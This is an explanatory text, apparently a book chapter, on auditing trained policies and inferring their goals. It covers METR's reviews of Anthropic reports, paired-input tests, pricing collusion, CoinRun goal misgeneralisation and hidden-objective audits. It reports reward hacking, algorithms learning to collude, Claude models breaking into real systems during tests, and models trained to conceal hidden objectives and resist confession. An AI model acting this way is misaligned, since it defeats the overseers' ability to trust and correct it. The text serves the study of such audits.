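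Auditors can easily understate uncertainty because decisions from the same trip tend to resemble each other. Suppose they collect 100 decisions from each of 100 trips, and decisions within a trip have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 920 independent decisions.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What auditors can do | What remains uncertain |
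|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Submit chosen inputs and compare the responses | How often those inputs occur, and whether customers get the same version |
| Logs of use | Measure what the policy did to real people, and how often | What it would do in situations that haven't arisen |
| Training records | Check the reward, look for test cases in the training data and see which versions the company rejected | How the final policy behaves |
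| Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Run any number of tests on an exact copy, examine its internal workings and try retraining it | How people and other systems respond to it in use |

Logs are useful only if they are genuine. Auditors can replay recorded actions in the same environment to check that they produce the recorded results, but Liu (2026) points out in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that this can't show whether whoever made the record was honest. Ghosh's signed records partly address this by keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach, though auditors still have to trust whoever runs the recorder.

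A company can also show outside auditors more than it shows the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, working only from the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

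After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Such a right is still a weakness in an audit, because if companies block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will make their systems look safer than they are.

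According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. METR used this wider access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) to examine a different danger, that models could automate research and development. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

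Readers can't check much of the evidence from that exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Auditors should negotiate at least these rights before they start. METR's March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report also listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see which evidence they had to take on trust.

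Auditors can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject its evidence. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR relied on evidence that had appeared after the model's release, and found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic's summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a negative one.

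### A paired-input test

To test the claim about the taxis, the auditors build 1,000 pairs of simulated crossings. The two crossings in each pair have identical position, speed, light and traffic, but the person crossing is on foot in one (group A) and in a wheelchair in the other (group B). The auditors record whether the taxi gives way.

In 940 pairs it does the same thing both times. In 42 it gives way only to the person on foot, and in 18 only to the wheelchair user. If the policy favoured neither group, each of the 60 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs against group B and $c$ against group A, the test statistic is

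$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{42 - 18}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 3.1$$

This is McNemar's test. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 500 attempts. If the auditors had tested 20 characteristics and reported only the most striking, the chance of at least one such split arising by luck could be as high as 4%, so they need to report how many they tested.

$z$ doesn't measure the size of the difference. The taxi gave way to wheelchair users in 24 fewer cases out of 1,000, a gap of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.9. If the same 60 differing pairs had come from 100,000 pairs, $z$ would still be 3.1, but the gap would be only 0.024 percentage points.

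Some policies choose at random among several actions, as language models usually do, so auditors should also run identical inputs twice. If 60 of 1,000 pairs of identical inputs also produce different results, chance could explain the number of differences in the main test. It would not explain the 42–18 split, because chance favours neither side.

Auditors can miss a policy's effects on a group if their test holds constant the traits that differ between groups. A wheelchair user may cross the street at a different speed from someone on foot, and a policy that responds badly to that speed will pass a test in which both move identically. A video app that doesn't observe age will pass any test that changes only the age on a viewer's account, even if it infers age from when she watches and what she likes. To find such effects, auditors have to use logs to compare outcomes for real members of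 each group.

The test shows that the taxi treats the two groups differently, but not whether the difference is unjust. If the difference had been reversed, some people would defend it because a wheelchair user may find it harder to get out of the way. When auditors test whether a car uses a signal that marks a school, they hope to find a difference, and a $z$ near zero could mean that the car ignores the signal.

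### When a mistake is the right move

A reinforcement learning policy makes decisions in sequence, so auditors who judge one decision have to make assumptions about later ones. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using trading policies that often chose not to trade.

Suppose buying a share costs 1 in fees, selling it costs another 1, and its price is likely to rise by 0.5 a minute for ten minutes. A trader who buys and holds for all ten earns 5 − 2 = 3, so a policy that does nothing has made a mistake compared with that trader. But if the policy would have sold after one minute, buying would have earned it 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so doing nothing was right for it.

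Zeng and colleagues trained 50 policies in a simulated market where a hidden signal partly predicted returns. Each policy saw only its own position and a noisy reading of the signal, with noise as large as the signal's normal variation. The team then froze the policies and audited their inaction in stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare with a near-optimal trader that remembers all past readings | 49 of 50 policies wrongly passed up more than a tenth of the value of trading |
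| Limit the comparison to information the policy had | 38 of 50 did |
| Change one decision, then let the policy carry on as before | 99.3% of the apparent missed value came from trades that would have done worse than inaction |
| Replace the policy's rule at every step | All 50 earned more |

The last two results are compatible, as in the share example, where buying once loses money but buying and holding makes money. An auditor who stopped at the third stage would have concluded that the policies were right not to trade and missed a better rule. The new rule gained an average of 0.245 per step, in a market where the random part of each return had a standard deviation of 1.

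Whether the policies appeared to improve also depended on the measure used. When Zeng and colleagues gave newly trained policies the last eight readings instead of one, the number flagged for inaction fell from 49 to 38, but the average missed value barely changed (0.243 before and 0.252 after).

The team also tested the audit by planting three faults: hiding information, forcing inaction and spoiling later decisions. The audit identified each one correctly. Few audits of deployed systems include such a check, although an audit could find no faults simply because its method doesn't work.

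A test on historical Bitcoin prices is less conclusive. Zeng and colleagues trained 50 policies on data from 2021 to 2023 and added a hand-written rule that sometimes overrode a decision to hold and then kept the new position for an hour. With its settings chosen using 2024 data, the rule improved net daily results in 2025 by an average of 135 basis points (1.35%) and helped 46 of the 50 policies. Trading gains before fees fell by 4 basis points, while fees fell by 139. The rule helped mainly by making the policies trade less, and not trading at all would have avoided fees entirely. The team doesn't claim that the improved policies made money.

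### Turning a policy into rules

A list of rules such as "if the pole leans right and the cart is moving left, push right" is easier to review than a neural network. Liu used two standard control problems to test how far auditors can rely on such lists. In CartPole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings a two-jointed arm upwards.

Liu trained eight policies for each problem and divided every measurement into four bands, giving 256 possible conditions in CartPole and 4,096 in Acrobot. A program then derived rules from each policy's behavior, linking conditions to actions, each with a confidence score.

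An early version kept only rules with high confidence, and none of the rules in the resulting policies applied to any situation they met (100% blind spots). Even in the later version, a single policy's rules covered only about 60% of the conditions observed in CartPole and 35% in Acrobot. A list of confident rules doesn't show a reviewer which situations have no rule, so it needs a coverage figure.

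Policies with similar rules also didn't necessarily behave similarly. The overlap between two policies' rules averaged 0.56, where 0 means no rules in common and 1 means identical sets. Two lists of 100 rules with 72 in common would score about that. But in new situations the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu couldn't distinguish from chance. The four-band division may partly explain this, because it groups situations that a policy treats differently, and Liu tried no other division. An auditor therefore can't approve a retrained policy just because its rules look like the old one's.

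Recording the wrong behaviour caused another failure. Liu first built the Acrobot rules from actions sampled during training, which include random exploration, but tested them in a setting where policies always take their highest-rated action. When rules conflicted, following the most confident one worked worse than picking one at random. After Liu rebuilt the rules from the highest-rated actions, following the most confident rule worked better than picking at random.

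### Pricing algorithms and the law on collusion

Online sellers can use reinforcement learning to set prices, with profit as the reward. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements between rivals to raise prices, but learning algorithms may arrive at high prices without any agreement.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each algorithm saw the previous round's prices but couldn't communicate in any other way. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

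The team then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels sustain high prices. The experiment shows that algorithms can learn to collude, but the simulated market was much simpler and more stable than most real ones, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often collusion occurs in practice.

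A regulator can't usually run such an experiment on a real market. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing a seller's own records for regret, the extra profit it could have earned by charging something else. In its simplest form, calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t = p}\bigl[u_t(p') - u_t(p)\bigr]$$

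where $p_t$ is the price charged in round $t$ and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that a price of $p$ would have earned, given the rivals' prices in that round. For each price $p$ that the seller used, the formula finds the single replacement $p'$ that would have earned most in those rounds.

Suppose two sellers both charge 10, and one of them considers charging 9:

| Price (rival charges 10) | Units sold | Profit if each unit costs 4 | Profit if each unit costs 8 |
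|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 300 | 100 |
| 9 | 80 | 400 | 80 |

With a unit cost of 4, the seller gives up at least 100 a round by not undercutting. A competitive seller would take that money, so high regret suggests collusion. The calculation leaves out retaliation in later rounds. Ignoring what came next led to a wrong verdict in the trading audit, but here the omission is deliberate, because fear of retaliation keeps colluding sellers' prices high.

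A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what one fixed price would have earned throughout. Suppose two sellers both charge 10 in half the rounds and 6 in the rest, and each earns 300 at the higher price and 100 at the lower, an average of 200. Always charging 9 would earn a seller 400 when the rival charges 10 and, if nobody pays 9 when the rival charges 6, nothing otherwise, which also averages 200. If no other fixed price does better, the weaker measure shows no regret. But replacing only the 10s with 9s would average 250, so calibrated regret is at least 50. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that an opponent can manipulate algorithms that meet only the weaker standard into charging more than the competitive price.

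The regulator needs a record of each price, the probability with which the algorithm chose it, and the resulting sales. It can then use importance weights to estimate the profit from other prices, as researchers do when they use hospital records to evaluate treatments other than the ones patients received. A seller that never charges 9 has no sales figures for 9, so the original test required an algorithm to give every price some chance. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret that fits the data, so gaps in the record raise the seller's estimated regret.

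Since the regulator may not know the seller's costs, the original test uses "plausible" regret, calculated with the cost most favourable to the seller. The regulator sets a regret limit $\bar r$ and an error probability $\alpha$. A seller whose true regret is at most $\bar r$, and whose records are adequate, passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose plausible regret is at least $2\bar r$ fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With a limit of 10 and an error probability of 5%, a seller with a true regret of 8 and adequate records would pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a plausible regret of 25 would fail at least 95% of the time. The test gives no guarantee either way for a seller with a plausible regret of 15.

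Colluding sellers can also pass the audit when the regulator is uncertain about their costs. In the table, a seller with a unit cost of 8 has no reason to undercut. If the regulator can't rule out that cost, a seller whose true cost is 4 can charge 10 and show no plausible regret for not charging 9.

The opposite error can occur when a badly designed algorithm charges too little and fails the test because of its high regret, although its customers benefit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang interpret the approach as suggesting a per se rule, under which certain conduct is illegal without proof that it caused harm. Such a rule would require sellers to price competently as well as independently. Legislators would have to decide whether that burden is acceptable, because a statistical test can't settle the question.

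### Reading the episodes behind a score

A rising score during training can mean that a policy is getting better at its task or at exploiting the reward. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on small budgets, Verma (2026) reports a case in which the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises but results on a separate test get worse, Verma advises engineers to look first at the parts of the reward and at the model's behaviour.

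Suppose an agent that answers questions gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each web search, up to five, to encourage it to check facts. At first it searches once and is right 60% of the time, for an average of 0.7 points. Later it searches five times, fills its working memory with irrelevant pages and is right 40% of the time. Its average rises to 0.9. Anyone who reads the logged episodes will see the pointless searches. If the log lists each part of the reward separately, they will also see that the search bonus grew from 0.1 to 0.5 while the average points for correct answers fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

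Verma proposes fixing such failures by gating the reward on correctness. If the search bonus counts only when the answer is right, the reward is 0.6 × 1.1, or 0.66, for the first behaviour and 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.60, for the second, so training no longer favours the extra searches.

The separate test has to be large enough to trust. Verma describes a ranking that was based on 36 test cases and changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 cases and about 4 with 500.

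Auditors can rarely read every episode. If 1% of episodes contain a particular cheat, auditors need to read about 300 at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Reading the highest-scoring episodes first is often quicker, because a cheat that greatly raises the score will be common among them. But some violations don't raise the score, so a random sample is still necessary.

Software can search far more episodes than human reviewers can, but only in the logs it receives. Anthropic used such searches to find the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

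Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it depends on the first stage detecting every sign of access and on Claude reliably judging transcripts from Claude models. Planting known violations among the transcripts would measure how many such a search misses.

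### How long an audit stays current

The taxi auditors can report that, at the kinds of crossing they simulated, version 4.2 gave way to wheelchair users less often than to people on foot, and roughly how much less often. They can't infer the policy's objective from this result, which applies only to that version. Even a small update can change how a policy behaves at crossings, so the finding is out of date once the company installs a retrained policy, unless someone repeats the test.

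Repeating a paired-input test in a simulator may take only hours. Audits that rely on logs take longer, because each new version of the policy has to run long enough to produce them. Suppose a video app's auditors want to see 30 cases of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. They need about 3 million sessions, which takes three days at a million sessions a day but 300 days at 10,000. If an app with 10,000 sessions a day retrains its policy every month, its auditors will never collect enough evidence about any one version.

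Outside reviews can also be slow. METR published its findings about the research abilities of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later.

An audit result can also go out of date while the policy stays the same. A pricing algorithm with low regret against one rival may have high regret a week after that rival changes its software. The taxi may encounter a new type of powered wheelchair that moves faster than any in the simulated pairs. The company will know when it has retrained the policy, but it may learn about the wheelchairs only if someone keeps comparing the people at real crossings with those in the test. Someone therefore has to decide before launch which changes, inside or outside the system, will require a new audit.

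## Working out what a trained policy is aiming at

Suppose a self-driving taxi slows down at every school in an audit. It may be responding to the children or to the school signs, and either would explain the behavior. At a playground without a sign, the taxi would slow down only if it were responding to the children. Auditors can't test every street, so they may want to know the policy's goal as well as its record. Knowing the goal would let them predict what the policy does in places they haven't tested.

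Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give prediction as a reason for attributing goals and beliefs to AI systems. People explain a bear's hibernation in the same way, as if the bear believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this helps them predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

A policy may have no goal in this sense, only a set of fixed responses. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check for this in a small grid world. They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a device with a fixed response to whatever lay in front of it. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The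 calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. It runs into trouble even when the observer knows the policy perfectly, because many rewards can have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe one large family of them. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with a potential of 0 for the state that ends the task. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

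$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are best under $R$ and $R'$. Along any route, the formula adds each potential at one step and subtracts it at the next, after discounting. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every route.

Suppose a delivery robot can be at the depot, at a street corner or at the customer's door, where the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. A "delivery reward" pays 10 for reaching the customer and nothing else. Giving the corner a potential of 20 and the other two states 0 produces a very different-looking "corner reward":

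| Move | Delivery reward | Corner reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to corner | 0 | 18 |
| Wait at the corner | 0 | −2 |
| Corner back to depot | 0 | −20 |
| Corner to customer | 10 | −10 |

Going straight to the customer is best under both rewards, although someone who read only the right-hand column might conclude that the robot likes the corner and dislikes customers. From the depot, that route is worth 9 under both (0.9 × 10 in one case and 18 − 0.9 × 10 in the other). Circling between depot and corner gains nothing, because the 20 lost by going back, once discounted, cancels the 18 gained by arriving.

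Engineers use such bonuses to speed up learning, but a program can learn the wrong behaviour if they leave out the subtraction. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) quotes researchers who rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

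The robot's two rewards predict the same behaviour only while the discount factor stays the same, so an auditor has reason to care which one is true. At a factor of 0.5, a robot with the delivery reward would still deliver, but one with the corner reward would go to the corner and wait there forever, because the total penalty is 4 for endless waiting and 10 for delivering.

Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can also imply different behaviour in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so both fit the same behaviour. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the action is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues,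 2022) proves a more general result for rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. Wherever the two environments' probabilities differ, a reward that fits behaviour in one can imply almost anything in the other. This is a problem for auditors who infer a goal in a simulator and use it to predict behaviour on the road.

### When the degree of rationality is unknown

So far the observer could assume that the policy was good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were writing about people, whose mistakes are systematic, but the argument applies to any policy. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy:

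$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that policy. The delivery robot may have a reward for making deliveries and a planner that chooses the best actions. It may equally have a reward for avoiding deliveries and a planner that always chooses the worst action. Or its planner may ignore rewards and send it to the customer regardless, in which case its reward could be anything. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever it does next.

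Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy's behaviour isn't enough to identify what it is aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants deliveries and plans well" and "wants to avoid deliveries and picks the worst plans for doing so" are about equally simple. Explanations in which the planner merely reproduces the behaviour are among the simplest. The explanation a person would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify each bias and its size. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it.

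Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or approximately rational behaviour, and that they can't get these assumptions from observation alone. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about each other's motives.

### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the choice

If an agent behaves optimally, observing it in well-chosen environments removes most of the ambiguity about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward as fully as possible. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

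Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that the agent picks better actions more often, with probabilities given by a known formula. With 3 states and 2 actions there are 6 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 3 independent probabilities, so 3 numbers remain free. An observer who sees the agent act under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant, but must know the discount factors. In a toy problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), where the observer did not know them, about 40% of the rewards that fitted the behaviour generalised poorly to new tasks.

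Other work tries to relax the assumption of rationality without dropping it entirely. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a method that learns a person's biases from many tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies even if the biases are assumed to be the same in every task, so the method needs a further assumption, such as that the person is close to rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect agents, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. Each agent rules out some rewards, so adding agents can only shrink the set that remains. If a stated limit is wrong, the method may rule out the true reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming rationality can produce worse guesses than ignoring the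 behaviour.

Auditors of a trained policy have some advantages over people who study human motives. They can read the discount factor in the specification and run the same policy in hundreds of environments. They also know that training favoured actions that earned reward, so the policy is unlikely to act systematically against its own goals. Its goal may still differ from the training reward.

### CoinRun: a correct reward and a different goal

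Langosco and colleagues showed why that step is unsafe. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and nothing else earns any, so the reward matches the designers' purpose exactly. The team trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

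When the coin was then placed at random, the policy still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward hacking because here the policy misses the reward too.

A success rate alone could have hidden the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the trained policy got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may be only because the trained policy got stuck or died less often.

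"Reach the coin" was now an unlikely goal, but "run right" and "reach the wall" both fitted the evidence. Langosco and colleagues tested between them by making the end wall passable. The policy reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "run right" predicted its behaviour better.

Similar mismatches appeared in other games. When a policy that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another policy was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

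More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the policy much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that policies trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

### Testing where candidate goals disagree

The 100,000 training levels said nothing about the coin, because every plausible goal recommended the same actions in all of them. Two changes to the game were enough to tell the three candidates apart:

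| Situation | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin in the middle | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| No coin, passable wall | No prediction | Stops at the wall | Runs through the wall |

Auditors should list the goals that fit the policy's behavior so far, find situations where those goals would lead to different actions, and test the policy there. For the taxi, they would simulate children without a school sign and a school sign without children. Even a thousand more tests at ordinary schools, where both are present, would rule out none of the candidate goals. If each test in the new situations rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten tests reduce 1,000 candidates to about one.

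The rule can only identify goals that are already on the list. A taxi might be slowing down for the speed bumps outside schools, and it would still pass both tests if the simulated children and signs always came with bumps. Auditors can look for missing goals by checking what else was present whenever the policy earned reward in training.

### Looking inside the network

Auditors with access to a policy's weights can also look for candidate goals in the network. A saliency map, or attribution map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made these maps for the CoinRun policy's critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. In a separate check on 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin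 made no discernible difference to its predictions.

The maps were hard to interpret in detail. Dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the predicted reward, so the team considered only the size of each effect, not its direction. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but not that the coin was unimportant. The maps could also have misled an auditor about the policy's goal, because the part of the network that chose actions moved the agent straight through the wall to which the critic had assigned a high value.

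In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing policies and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game and observing how the policy responds.

Researchers looking for planning inside networks have gone further by changing the network's internal activity. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right in 92% of positions where Leela found a single best line.

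A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the team replaced the network's activity at individual squares with its activity from an altered position. Doing this at certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probes to identify the routes the policy planned for itself and for the boxes, and could steer the policy along a different route by altering its internal activity to represent that route. This is stronger evidence than a map because the intervention could have failed. However, it shows only where the policy is heading in a particular puzzle, and the same route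 can serve more than one goal, as it did when the CoinRun policy was trained.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Language models present a further difficulty because what they say about their goals may be false. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective to find out whether auditors could uncover it.

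Researchers first trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models instead of a list of habits.

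Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways designed to get past its concealment, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, didn't find the objective. Because only one team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show how much each of them helped.

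Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI investigators. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach by building 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Most of the models rarely admitted to their behaviour. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right:

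| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model has to begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools didn't help, partly because it often didn't use them. The honesty adjustment did harm because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued them.

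Tools that look inside the network helped with some models. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without an extra tool and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. This is consistent with the 2025 exercise, in which the successful teams also had the training data.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Deliberately planted behaviours may also leave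 clearer traces than those that emerge in ordinary training, so failing to find a hidden goal with these tools is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### A correctly identified goal can still be the wrong one

Well-chosen tests can eliminate candidate goals, as the passable wall eliminated "reach the wall", and the remaining goal helps auditors predict behaviour in similar situations. To predict behaviour in less similar situations, they also need to know what the policy has learned about how the world works. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that aims for the best outcomes and knows exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients. Auditors want to know which treatment it will choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. One model of the disease fits all the data and gives success rates for these patients of 80% for treatment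 A and 20% for treatment B. Another fits equally well but gives 40% and 80%, so auditors cannot predict the system's choice even though they know its goal.

Even a goal that predicts everything a policy does may not be one the policy should have. Suppose auditors establish that a video app's policy aims at minutes watched, as its designers specified. This rules out goal misgeneralisation and lets the auditors predict that the policy will keep a tired viewer watching at two in the morning if it can. The designers may regard that as success and the viewer's family may regard it as harm, even if both accept everything in the audit. In CoinRun, the coin was the right goal only because the experimenters had chosen it.

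## Recording the choices and deciding who makes them

To contest a video app's aim of maximising minutes watched, a viewer's family needs to know that someone chose that aim, which alternatives the designers rejected, and who can change it. Designers can record this information in a Reward Report.

### The six parts of a Reward Report

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with a hypothetical deployment at a freeway exit near Oakland, California. Self-driving cars approaching the exit subscribe to a learned policy, which recommends accelerations and lanes to prevent stop-and-go waves. The system builds on real simulation research, but Gilbert and colleagues invented the problems that arise in the deployment.

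| Part | What designers record | In the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, and since when | Researchers built it, and Caltrans, the state transport department, runs it |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures people only watch, and known failures | The reward favours steady speed; officials also watch the number of vehicles per hour |
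| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who has a stake, and how people can contest it | Oakland and Berkeley can contest its performance every six weeks |
| Implementation | Reward details, observations, algorithm, data and limitations | The discount factor is 0.999 per step, which halves a reward's weight in just over two minutes |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how far their results carry over to real use | The policy did well on a simulated ring road, then on a simulated freeway |
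| Maintenance | When to review the system, what triggers an earlier review, and a change log | Any collision or near miss triggers a review |

The report prints the reward in full:

$$r_t = v_{\text{des}} - \lvert v_{\text{des}} - v_t \rvert - \alpha \sum_i \max(h_{\max} - h_i,\, 0)$$

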